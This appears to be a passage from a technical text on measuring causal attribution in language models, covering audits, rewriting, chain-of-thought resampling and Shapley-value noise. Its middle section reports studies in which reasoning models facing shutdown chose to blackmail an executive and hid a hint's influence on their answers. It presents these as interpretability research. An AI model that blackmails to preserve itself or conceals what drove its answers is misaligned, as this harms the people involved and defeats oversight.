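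The estimated effect of an attribute can depend heavily on the mix of profiles used to measure it. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai found that 88% of the conjoint studies they reviewed in political science gave every profile equal weight. They reanalysed one in which American voters chose between invented congressional candidates. With equal weights, being a woman lowered a candidate's chance of being chosen by only 0.09 percentage points. When they weighted the profiles to resemble actual members of Congress, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones.

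They recommend either drawing profiles from the population of interest or adjusting the weights afterwards. Reweighting is particularly easy after a full factorial audit of a language model, because the analyst already has an output for every combination of attributes and doesn't need to run the model again.

Hoffmann and colleagues excluded freelancers who had completed no projects but had a rating or a badge. Removing only such impossible profiles still leaves many unlikely ones, and the researchers acknowledge that their design gives up realism to isolate effects.

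The number of possible profiles grows quickly as attributes are added. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026), seven attributes with three values each and one with four make 8,748 patient profiles per scenario. Gandhi and Balas paired profiles at random in seven scenarios and asked OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest which patient should get a scarce resource, such as an earlier appointment. The prompt said that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit.

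Across 30,618 choices, describing a patient as Indigenous instead of White raised the chance of selection from 50% to 80.7%. Describing a patient as having a high-status job instead of hourly work lowered it to 30.5%. The model also chose the patient listed first 76.6% of the time. Gandhi and Balas caution that forcing a choice between equally needy patients probably exaggerates these effects, because an irrelevant detail can break the tie.

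Allowing ties can greatly change an audit's results. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using names to signal race and gender. The models ranked four applications equal every time when only the names differed, and also when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The two audits also differ in their models and tasks, and in whether the prompt states race outright, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to ties alone.

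When asked an open question about the purpose of these matched comparisons, the models described them as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time. In theory, changing only one attribute is the best way to isolate its effect, but such comparisons may also be the least like normal use.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found omitted-variable bias in one of their side experiments. With reworded instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower. But that experiment used only some of the applications, and those with Black names happened to be weaker. They averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for the comparison group. Comparing the same applications reduced the difference to 0.01. An analyst who runs only part of a factorial design therefore has to check that the attributes are still independent in that part.

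No design of this kind can separate the attributes that a name suggests. Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 first and last name pairs, five for each combination of race and gender, and they acknowledge that the names also suggest social class. Using several names per group shows whether one odd name is responsible for a result, but it can't separate the effect of class from that of race or gender if all the names in a group suggest the same class.

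### Changing one attribute by rewriting

A factorial design works well for attributes that can be filled in on a form, such as years of experience, but to vary tone or helpfulness, someone has to rewrite the text.

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) hired people to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing how each described the food, service, ambiance or noise while trying to leave everything else alone. This produced a collection of 15,089 texts. For 99% of the edits that targeted one of these aspects, at least three of five other readers agreed that the edit had achieved its goal. Changing the food from bad to good raised the readers' overall rating by 1.84 stars on average and the rating predicted by a BERT model by 1.90.

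Abraham and colleagues then checked whether existing explanation methods could predict the effects of such edits on the model. Most did worse than a simple baseline, which finds another original review with the desired ratings on all four aspects and compares the model's outputs on the two reviews. This baseline and a regression on all four aspects also beat a plain comparison of averages. One would expect this from the omitted-variable formula, since the plain comparison ignores the other three aspects.

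Human editing is slow and expensive, so newer work uses language models. *LIBERTy* (2026), a successor to CEBaB, first specifies how the concepts in a text affect each other. It then changes one concept, updates the concepts that depend on it, and has a language model write the new text. This measures the combined effect of changing the concept and those that depend on it, rather than the effect of changing that concept alone.

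The simpler method is to ask a language model to change one attribute "and nothing else", but the model also corrects spelling, adjusts the length and smooths the style. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses such rewrites to train reward models, calls them imperfect approximations because producing ideal ones is intractable.

One response is to make the edits more precise. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for the parts of an answer that show the attribute and directs the edit to them. Two language models then grade the edited answer from 1 to 10 on how well it changes the attribute and preserves the rest. One of them also wrote the edits, and either could easily miss a change that affects the reward model's score.

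### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) accept that rewrites are imperfect and try to make the errors cancel. Their method, *RATE*, rewrites each text to change the attribute and then rewrites the result to change it back. It then compares the rewards of the two rewrites, ignoring the original's reward.

Let R be the reward, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be rewrites of text y with and without the attribute. For a text that has the attribute, the estimated effect is

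R( Re(Re(y, 0), 1) ) − R( Re(y, 0) )

and for a text that lacks it,

R( Re(y, 1) ) − R( Re(Re(y, 1), 0) )

Both lines subtract the reward without the attribute from the reward with it. Averaging over all the texts gives the overall effect. Reber and colleagues also report the average for each group, because making a helpful answer unhelpful may not have the same effect as the opposite change.

They tested the method on an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did, then asked GPT-4o to change how each review began. GPT-4o also fixed the typos without being asked. The table shows the rewards for two of their examples and the effects calculated from them.

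| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

Comparing the two originals suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.4 points. The average drop is 1.0 with the single-rewrite method and 0.05 with the double-rewrite method. In the second review, GPT-4o also changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", and the next rewrite kept the change. Both texts that RATE compares contain this mistake, so it should have little effect on the difference between their scores.

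Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that the unintended changes follow the same distribution in both directions of the rewrite. The second is that their effect on the reward adds to the effect of everything else, without interactions. They stress that these conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary.

GPT-4o fixes typos whether it is adding or removing the attribute, so typo fixes satisfy the first assumption. Changes in length can violate it. Suppose a reward model ignores politeness but adds 0.01 points per word, and polite rewrites add 15 words while rude rewrites remove 15. The polite version is then always 15 words longer, and RATE estimates that politeness has an effect of 0.15. Rewriting again doesn't remove this error, because the change in length reverses when the attribute does.

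The first rewrite also has to make all the unintended changes. Once GPT-4o has fixed the typos, a second rewrite has none left to fix. But if every rewrite adds 15 words, the second rewrite is longer than the first. The resulting errors cancel in the overall average if half the originals are polite, but they distort the separate effects for polite and rude originals.

An analyst can partly check for such problems by comparing the lengths of the two rewrites and any other measurable attribute that might matter. The analyst can also compare the rewards of the originals and the double rewrites, because perfect rewrites would leave the distribution of rewards unchanged. Reber and colleagues made this comparison for sentiment and found a clear shift.

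In the full vowel experiment, the false effects from the plain comparison and the single-rewrite method grew as the share of misspelled words increased, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. Another test used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of length, with film reviews selected to strengthen the correlation between length and positive sentiment in steps. As the correlation rose, the plain comparison's estimate grew, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, and RATE's estimate hardly changed.

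They then applied both RATE and the plain comparison to several leading reward models. The plain comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The company NCSOFT had designed one of these models to correct biases in an earlier model, including a preference for long answers. RATE suggested that the improvement on length was smaller than it looked, and that the new model might have started to penalise complexity.

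Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be largely a product of comparisons that don't control for other attributes. Researchers still measure the bias this way. *One Bias After Another* (2026), for example, reports rank correlations between length and reward of 0.37 and 0.27 for two models before any correction. Those figures alone don't show whether the models reward length itself or the extra information in longer answers.

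However, RATE's estimate depends on how GPT-4o lengthens a text. If GPT-4o mostly adds padding, a small effect shows that the reward model doesn't reward that kind of padding. People who write long answers may instead add examples or detail, which the reward model may reward. GPT-4o also writes both texts in every comparison, so RATE would not detect an effect that occurs only in clumsy writing.

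The method is fairly cheap; rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. Reber and colleagues developed it for reward models, but the same calculation works for any numerical model output, such as the log-probability of a given answer.

### When the analyst has only existing texts

An analyst who has a company's past prompts and outputs but can't run the model on new prompts has to adjust for the rest of the text statistically. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) developed a method for this in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*. They studied how texts affect human readers, but the same statistics apply to how prompts affect a language model's outputs.

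An attribute of a text can have both a natural and an isolated effect on a model's output. The natural effect is the difference in output between texts with and without the attribute as they occur, so it includes the effects of everything that tends to accompany the attribute. The isolated effect is the difference that remains when the rest of the text has the same distribution in both groups. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot gives angry customers worse answers needs the natural effect of swearing, since angry customers swear more. An engineer deciding whether to filter out swearing needs the isolated effect.

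To estimate the isolated effect, Lin and colleagues summarise the rest of each text as a list of numbers, such as word categories or an embedding. One model predicts the output from the attribute and the summary, and another predicts the attribute from the summary alone. The estimate combines the two and is correct on average if either model is, provided the summary contains everything relevant. Any summary leaves something out, so they also give a bound on the resulting bias:

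|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

Here σ², called fidelity, is the average squared error in predicting the output, and lower is better. The term ν² measures overlap, the extent to which similar texts occur both with and without the attribute. It is the average squared weight of the texts, where a text gets more weight if its attribute value is unlikely given its summary. The analyst has to choose C_Y and C_D, which describe how much the missing information would help to predict the output and the attribute, respectively.

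The overlap term is closely related to variance inflation. Suppose the attribute is present in half the texts, and the summary is a single yes-or-no feature that is also present in half of them and has a correlation of ρ with the attribute. Then

ν² = 4 / (1 − ρ²)

With σ = 1 and both C values at 0.2, the maximum bias rises from 0.08 when ρ is 0 to 0.18 when ρ is 0.9. So correlation makes the estimate less precise and also increases how much bias the summary's omissions can cause.

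A more detailed summary predicts the output better but also tends to reveal whether the attribute is present, which leaves few comparable texts. Lin and colleagues ran a test on Amazon reviews with a simulated outcome, so they knew the true effects of ten word categories. Their estimates moved closer to the truth as they adjusted for more of the other categories, from two up to nine, because the gain in prediction outweighed the loss of overlap.

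A harder test used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, for which a clinical trial had measured the true difference. One detailed embedding, MPNet, had very poor overlap. Shortening it to 200 numbers moved the estimate from outside the trial's confidence interval to inside it. A much simpler summary based on word categories gave the estimate closest to the true difference. But all the estimates were imprecise, and their confidence intervals all included both zero and the true difference.

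Lin and colleagues also suggest judging which values of C_Y and C_D are plausible by leaving out something known to matter and measuring how much explanatory power is lost. They masked the drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss" in the posts. Even with that much information missing, the bound on bias left the best estimate above zero. The bound doesn't cover sampling error, so it doesn't help when an estimate's confidence interval already includes zero.

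## Reasoning steps that the model writes again after removal

Many current language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer, so an analyst can score how much each sentence affects the answer. The sentences depend strongly on one another, since each usually follows from earlier ones.

Suppose the prompt gives the years in which the Kelder Bridge opened and closed, and a user asks how long it was in use. The model writes three steps and then answers "48 years":

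1. The bridge opened in 1931.
2. It closed in 1979.
3. 1979 − 1931 = 48.

If the analyst deletes step 1 and keeps the rest, the answer will hardly change, because step 3 already contains the result. But step 1 influenced step 3 when the model wrote it. If step 1 had contained 1913, the result in step 3 would probably have been 66.

The analyst could instead delete step 1 and everything after it, then let the model continue. But the opening year is still in the prompt, so the model will probably write the year again and reach the same answer. The score is again close to zero, this time because the model replaced the deleted information.

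### Deleting a step and keeping the later ones

Suppose the model must answer immediately, and gets the answer right if step 3 is present or if steps 1 and 2 both are. Leave-one-out gives all three steps a score of 0. Shapley values give 2/3 to step 3 and 1/6 each to steps 1 and 2, because step 1 makes a difference only if it is added after step 2 and before step 3, and likewise for step 2 with step 1. This is better than three zeros, but step 3 gets most of the credit even though it only combines the other two.

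*Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* (Gao, 2023) was an early attempt to score reasoning this way, using school mathematics problems. Gao changed a randomly chosen number in a correct piece of reasoning by up to 3, discarded everything after it and let the model continue. GPT-4 still reached the right answer in 68% of cases, compared with 33% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 may have treated the wrong number as a typo, or worked out the right one without writing it down.

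Gao replaced sets of numbers with underscores and used Shapley values to estimate each number's effect on the log-probability of each later number. Gao chose this method because changing only one copy of a repeated number may have little effect. In the one example Gao measured, credit was spread, on average, about as widely as an even split among 2.2 numbers for the oldest model and 3.1 for GPT-4.

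A commenter objected that Shapley values add units in any order, whereas order matters in text. The calculation never rearranges the text, but the objection is partly right because some of the sets being averaged contain step 3 without the steps it was derived from. The model would rarely write such a text.

A newer deletion method also shows how the steps depend on each other. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) deletes each sentence in turn, keeps the rest, and measures the change in the log-probability of every later sentence and of the answer. In the bridge example, deleting step 1 would make step 3 less likely, so the analyst could trace the influence of step 1 through step 3. The method needs about one run per sentence and generates no text.

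Repeated facts remain a problem because the method removes only one sentence at a time by default. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz ran into this in *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a short 2026 project in which they removed facts from descriptions of criminal cases. They found that the sentences in the model's reasoning that changed most were the ones restating the missing fact, and concluded that finding any deeper influence would probably require removing the restatements too.

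### Resampling from a chosen sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model write the later sentences again. To score sentence i, they proceed as follows:

1. Keep only the text before sentence i and have the model continue to an answer 100 times.
2. Do the same with sentence i left in place.
3. From the first set, keep only the continuations whose next sentence differs in meaning from sentence i.
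4. Compare the answers in the two sets.

The score, which they call counterfactual importance, is

importance(i) = D_KL( answers when the next sentence differs from i ‖ answers when i is present )

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the earlier discussion of missingness bias. To judge whether two sentences differ in meaning, they compare the sentences' embeddings. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, and anything below 0.8 counts as different.

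The analysis covered a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's solutions to ten difficult mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work had higher importance than those that recalled facts or carried out calculations. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

Earlier researchers had often interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once. Calculations looked most important by that measure. One problem shows why the results differ. The model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, and it was heading for the wrong answer, 20. In sentence 13, it proposed converting the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reached the right answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing an immediate answer after sentence 13 produced no such rise because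 the model had not yet done the conversion.

The importance of planning may be specific to mathematics. When JeaniceK and colleagues repeated the resampling with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 18 ambiguous criminal cases, the most important sentences mostly recalled facts, which is plausible because the task is largely weighing evidence.

### Keeping an idea out of the whole continuation

Counterfactual importance requires only that the next sentence differ from the removed one. In the bridge example, the model might begin with the closing year and give the opening year one sentence later. This continuation would count as one without step 1, although it contains the same information.

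Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore measure how hard an idea is to remove. They remove a sentence, let the model continue, and look for the most similar sentence in the new text. If that sentence is similar enough to the one they removed, they cut the text at that point and let the model continue again. The idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survives.

They also define a stricter score, counterfactual++ importance, which has the same formula but uses only continuations in which no sentence anywhere resembles the original. The table shows the difference for step 1 of the bridge example, using invented counts. When step 1 is present, 95 of 100 continuations give the answer 48.

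| Continuations without the original step 1 | Number | Answering 48 | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 100 | 92 | 0.008 |
| next sentence differs | 40 | 35 | 0.043 |
| opening year never appears | 4 | 1 | 1.70 |

The model nearly always recovers the opening year, so only the last row shows how much the answer depends on it.

Macar and colleagues used a scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. All types of sentence had roughly the same importance under the original measure, but sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had distinctly higher importance under the stricter one. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" had an importance of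 only about 0.001 to 0.003 under the stricter measure. They were also the least resilient, disappearing after about one to four rounds of removal.

The measure itself probably produces part of the result for plans. A continuation with no sentence resembling a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to end in a threat, so the comparison comes close to sorting continuations by their outcome.

The low score for survival statements is more surprising, and Macar and colleagues suggest that these statements are rationalisations rather than causes. Inserting extra ones also had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. But the emails announcing the shutdown stay in the prompt, so the reason to care about survival remains even when every sentence about it is removed. A low score therefore shows that the sentences were unnecessary, but the idea may still have played a part, as with a passage that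 repeats information the model already has. Macar and colleagues also caution that the finding isn't definitive, because the model's internal computation may differ from what it writes.

An influence can also be spread over so many sentences that none of them scores highly. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues added a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" to multiple-choice questions. They selected 40 pieces of reasoning that reached the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and gave the model increasingly long opening portions of this reasoning. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) similarly found that a model's tendency to agree with the user builds up as it writes.

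### Should a step count if the model would repeat it?

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) object to both the divergence and the filtering. The divergence doesn't show whether a sentence moved the model towards its answer or away from it. It can also be large because probability shifted between two answers irrelevant to the analysis. When almost every continuation repeats the original sentence, the filter leaves too few for a reliable estimate. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this last problem and give fewer than ten continuations as an example.

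Du, Hoyle and colleagues use a quantity from reinforcement learning instead, called advantage:

advantage(i) = share of continuations reaching the original answer after sentence i − share reaching it from just before sentence i

Without filtering, step 1 of the bridge example has an advantage of 95% − 92%, or 3 percentage points. A step can be logically necessary and still have an advantage of zero if the model would have written it anyway. They don't consider this a flaw, because writing such a step doesn't change the answer the model is likely to reach.

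An engineer needs the advantage to find where a solution went wrong, but needs the stricter counterfactual++ importance score to find out whether the answer depends on an idea, because an idea that the model is certain to write can still be essential.

Macar and colleagues used a measure equivalent to advantage to study how a model screens résumés. When its reasoning contained the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the model rejected the candidate 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had almost no effect because earlier sentences had already settled the decision.

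Steps with a large advantage are rare. Du, Hoyle and colleagues generated 50 continuations from each step of a small model's solutions to mathematics problems. Only about 2% of steps clearly changed the chance of reaching the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. These steps are also hard to recognise by reading them. In one solution, two sentences suggested that there might be a mistake in the setup, but one had no effect while the other raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

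### Inserting sentences that the model did not write

Writing a replacement sentence by hand would take much less computation than generating many continuations and selecting suitable ones. Macar and colleagues tested whether this works by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Some came from the model's own continuations at that point in the text. Others were written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's reasoning elsewhere. The table shows how the next 128 characters changed in the blackmail scenario.

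| Source of the inserted sentence | No effect | Acknowledged, same plan | Changed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| same model, other context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| resampled at that point | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

The model ignored about a quarter of the foreign sentences but only 11% of the resampled ones. Most of that difference came from the model acknowledging more of the resampled sentences without changing its plan, so the two kinds had similar immediate effects on plans. Final outcomes differed more, because foreign sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail on average, while some types of resampled sentence eliminated it.

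In conference slides on the same work, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model may disregard an inserted sentence because it seems foreign or irrelevant. The table supports irrelevance more, since sentences the same model wrote in another context did no better than handwritten ones. A resampled sentence can respond to the specific idea before it, while a general expression of doubt may have nothing to refer to.

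The advantage of resampled sentences over handwritten ones only partly held in mathematics. The model ignored 32.3% of resampled sentences and 9.2% of handwritten ones, although the resampled ones had a slightly larger average effect on a five-point scale. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context.

### Rare continuations, thresholds and cost

The stricter measure often depends on a few unusual continuations. In the bridge example, only four continuations never mention the opening year. If one more of those four had answered 48, the importance would have fallen from 1.70 to 0.83.

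More continuations would reduce this chance variation, but they wouldn't make the four typical. The model may have left out the opening year because it misread the question, and the misreading could have caused the wrong answer by itself. A continuation that stops early also has less room to repeat the missing idea. Because the filter selects continuations by what the model wrote later, the selected ones can differ from the rest in ways unrelated to the removed sentence. An analyst can partly check for this by comparing the lengths of the selected and rejected continuations and reading some of each.

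The similarity threshold is another weak point. *Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches* both set it at the median similarity in their data. In *Thought Anchors*, this means that about half of all replacement sentences count as different, however much they differ. Two sentences that differ only in giving 1913 or 1931 would probably count as the same, so the filter would discard a replacement that changes the answer. When a sentence's content is a number or a name, it would be safer to compare the numbers or names directly.

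Resampling also takes a lot of computation. The solutions that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. At 100 continuations per sentence, a solution of that length requires 14,400 continuations, or roughly 30 million tokens if each is as long as the text it replaces. Macar and colleagues therefore consider the method more suitable for later analysis than for monitoring a model as it works. They suggest concentrating on the positions that matter most. In the résumé study, they generated only one continuation per sentence but pooled similar sentences from 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of a résumé.

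The continuations have to come from the model under study, starting from its own earlier text, which rules out commercial services that show only a summary of the reasoning or don't let users restart it partway through. Using a smaller model would save money, but it would measure how the smaller model responds to the reasoning. Even the original model may behave differently after text that it didn't write. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models can recognise their own output, and that a model's next words become less predictable after inserted text that differs from what it was about to write.

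## Sampling noise and rankings that change between runs

The score of a reasoning step can depend on a few random continuations. Most other attribution scores also change between runs, for three main reasons. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Many methods also alter the prompts at random, by deciding each change with a coin flip or shuffling the order of passages. Finally, developers replace their models, so a later analysis may describe a different model.

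This noise rarely changes the rank of a unit whose score is far above the rest, but it can reorder units that are nearly tied, and correlated units produce many near-ties. Passages A and B both state that the Kelder Bridge opened in 1931, so most scoring rules give them almost the same score, and a little noise determines which one ranks first.

### How many runs a near-tie needs

Let Δ be the true gap between two scores, and σ the standard deviation of the measured gap in a single run. If the noise is roughly normal,

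chance of the wrong order = Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The chance is 16% when the gap equals σ and 46% when the gap is a tenth of σ. Averaging n independent runs divides σ by √n, so getting the chance of a wrong order down to 5% takes

n = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

runs. Halving the gap quadruples the number.

Dependence shrinks the gap, and it can also increase the noise. Suppose passage A alone gives v = 1, passage B is slightly less clear and gives v = 0.9 alone, and both together give v = 1. Another 20 passages have no effect on the answer. The exact Shapley values are 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, but there are too many subsets to test, so the analyst adds the passages in random orders. When A comes before B, A gets 1 and B gets 0, a gap of 1. When B comes first, it gets 0.9 and A gets 0.1, a gap of −0.8. The gap averages 0.1 with a standard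 deviation of 0.9, so the analyst needs

n = 2.71 × 0.9² / 0.1² ≈ 220 orders

Now suppose that A and B gave different facts, which contributed 0.55 and 0.45 regardless of what else was in the prompt. The Shapley values would be the same as before, but a single order would be enough to calculate them because every order would give the same result.

Pairing each random order with its reverse removes this noise, since A comes before B in exactly one of the two orders. It helps less with five copies of a fact, because each pair of orders credits only two of them. A coin-flip surrogate has a similar problem. After 32 runs, the weights of two exact copies typically differ by about 0.13, although both should be 0.5.

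Random answers add more noise. Suppose the interface returns only text, and the analyst scores each passage by how often the answer still gives 1931 without it. The true shares are 90% without A and 92% without B, so A matters slightly more. With 40 answers per prompt, the measured gap has a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, and B would wrongly rank above A about 38% of the time. Getting this down to 5% takes

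n = 2.71 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.08) / 0.02² ≈ 1,100 answers

for each of the two prompts. If only A gave the date, removing it would lower the share to almost zero, and a few answers would show that A matters more than B.

Log-probabilities remove most of this noise, because the analyst can read the probability of the original answer instead of estimating it. Some noise remains if the model reasons before answering, since the probability then depends on the reasoning. If the analyst has only text and a fixed budget, trying a new set of deletions each time is usually better than repeating the same altered prompt, because it averages out the noise from the choice of deletions and also the randomness of the answers. Repeating a prompt averages out only the randomness of the answers.

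Near-ties also occur between units that don't repeat each other. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024) asked language models to choose between two flights and estimated a Shapley value for each of the 49 words and other pieces of the prompt. The figures here come from a later, rewritten version that uses newer models. After 1,000 random orders, the price "$200" scored 0.19 and the travel time "5 hours" scored −0.20, each with a standard error of 0.02, which is too imprecise to show which had the larger effect. If the true effects differ in size by 0.01 and the two errors are independent, telling them apart would take about 22,000 orders, or roughly a million prompts.

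### What random output does to Shapley values

Shapley values are popular partly because they obey certain rules. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, worked out what happens to three of these rules when the model's output is random:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the total effect, v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two units that have the same effect on every set of other units get the same score.
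- Null player: a unit that never changes the output gets zero.

Random output breaks efficiency. With two passages, the scores are

φ(A) = ½ (v({A}) − v(∅)) + ½ (v({A, B}) − v({B}))

φ(B) = ½ (v({B}) − v(∅)) + ½ (v({A, B}) − v({A}))

When the analyst adds φ(A) and φ(B), v({A}) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it should cancel. But suppose the program queries the model separately for each, and measures v({A}) as 0.9 when computing φ(A) and 0.7 when computing φ(B). The total is then off by 0.1.

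Symmetry and the null-player rule hold only conditionally. Symmetry guarantees two passages identical scores if they produce identical measurements in every set. When answers are random, even exact copies rarely produce identical measurements, so the guarantee seldom applies.

Caching restores all three rules. The program stores one result for each subset and reuses it wherever that subset appears in the formula. This also reduces the number of queries for ten passages from 10,240 to 1,024. However, each stored result is still random, so caching doesn't make the scores more accurate, and a second analysis with an empty cache could rank the passages differently. Naudot and colleagues warn that cached scores may make the model look less random than it is.

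Averaging several answers per subset makes the scores steadier, but efficiency still fails if the program draws new answers each time the subset comes up. The simple solution is to average many answers for each subset and cache the average.

Fixed decoding, which means always choosing the most likely token or using the same random seed, also restores the rules if the output is identical every time. This isn't always guaranteed with hosted models. Fixed decoding changes what the scores describe, too. If users receive randomly sampled answers, scores based on the most likely answer may not reflect a shift in how often the others appear.

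Naudot and colleagues also examined a method that needs less computation. It calculates Shapley values within a sliding window of neighbouring units and keeps everything outside the window. This method violates efficiency and symmetry even for a model with no randomness, and it scores duplicates poorly. Suppose the first two of four passages are exact copies and the window covers three passages. In the window that contains both copies, each gets ½. The other window contains only the second copy, which gets 0 because the first is always present. After averaging, the copies score ½ and ¼. If two copies are too far apart to share a window, both score 0.

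Naudot and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini name a patient's most likely disease from a list of symptoms, with each symptom as a unit. They compared each faster method with the uncached Shapley calculation. The cached scores stayed close to it as the number of symptoms grew, while leave-one-out scores fluctuated and the sliding window fell in between. Randomness is only one possible reason for the differences. Diseases tend to cause several symptoms together, so the symptoms are probably redundant, and leave-one-out would then differ from Shapley even if the model's answers never varied.

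### Comparing samples of answers

*Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, the method that Rauba and colleagues use for auditing, deals with random answers directly. It scores each word as follows:

1. Replace the word with a near neighbour in meaning. In the experiments, GPT-4 suggested the replacements.
2. Collect many answers to both the original and the altered prompt. The published code defaults to 40 for each.
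3. Convert every answer into an embedding and calculate the energy distance between the two groups.
4. Test whether a distance this large could easily arise by chance.
5. Average the results over several replacements and over every place where the word occurs.

The energy distance is

2 × (average distance between the groups) − (average distance within the original group) − (average distance within the altered group)

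If the average distance is 0.30 between the groups and 0.25 and 0.27 within them, the energy distance is 2 × 0.30 − (0.25 + 0.27) = 0.08. Subtracting the distances within each group prevents ordinary variation between answers from counting as an effect of the word.

For the test, the program mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two new groups, and recalculates the distance. It repeats this 500 times by default. The p-value is the share of these random splits that give a distance at least as large as the real one. A low p-value means chance alone would rarely produce a distance that large.

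Averaging p-values across a word's replacements can hide strong evidence that one of them changes the answers. For example, p-values of 0.001, 0.6 and 0.6 average to 0.40. A long prompt also involves many tests. With valid p-values and a cutoff of 0.05, about five out of 100 irrelevant words would look significant by chance. The number of answers needed also grows with prompt length. A prompt of 100 different words, with three replacements each, needs about 12,000 answers.

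A high p-value doesn't show that the model ignores the information a word carries. If an analyst changes "opened" to "launched" in passage A, the answers hardly change because passage B still gives the date. Drawing 40,000 answers instead of 40 would only make the analyst more certain that the effect of this one edit is close to zero.

The medical prompt in Rauba and colleagues' clinical example has this problem. It describes breathlessness, swollen legs and congestion in the lungs, and also names the diagnosis, congestive heart failure. None of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect, which they took as a sign that the model is stable. Redundancy is another plausible explanation, because changing any one word leaves plenty of evidence for the same diagnosis. Rauba and colleagues leave changes to several tokens at once for future work, and note that this extension couldn't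 treat different levels of the text, such as tokens and sentences, as independent.

Rauba and colleagues also compared word rankings across seven models. The rank correlation was only 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and no pair of models exceeded 0.44. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fluctuated with few answers per prompt but stabilized with more, so sampling noise probably doesn't fully explain the low value. Still, it would help to run the analysis twice on the same model. If those two rankings had a correlation of only 0.5, a low correlation between different models would be much less surprising.

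### The wording of the prompt

Repeating a prompt also can't show how much the result depends on the prompt's wording. Mohammadi makes this point about studies that use language models as stand-ins for human respondents. In the flight experiment, models chose between a five-hour flight for $200 and a two-hour flight for $350. Mohammadi read the models' exact probabilities, so random sampling did not affect the results. For Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta, adding four invisible characters after the question raised the probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531.

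Mohammadi then tested whether writing "only $200" made the model more likely to choose the cheaper flight. With the original wording, it did. But across 1,024 versions of the question that combined ten small edits, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option", adding "only" raised that probability in 347, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248. Even the effect of a $150 price rise depended on the wording, at −3.25 in log-odds with the original wording and −2.50 with all ten edits.

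The standard error of 0.02 in the near-tie example therefore applies only to that exact prompt. To draw conclusions about how the model responds to prices, an analyst should also compare scores across several wordings of the template.

### The Attribution Impossibility

Near-ties are harder to settle when the model itself changes, because additional runs on one model can't show how another would rank the same units. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a limit on what any ranking can do in this situation. Their theorem concerns three properties:

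- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher score in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model under consideration.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

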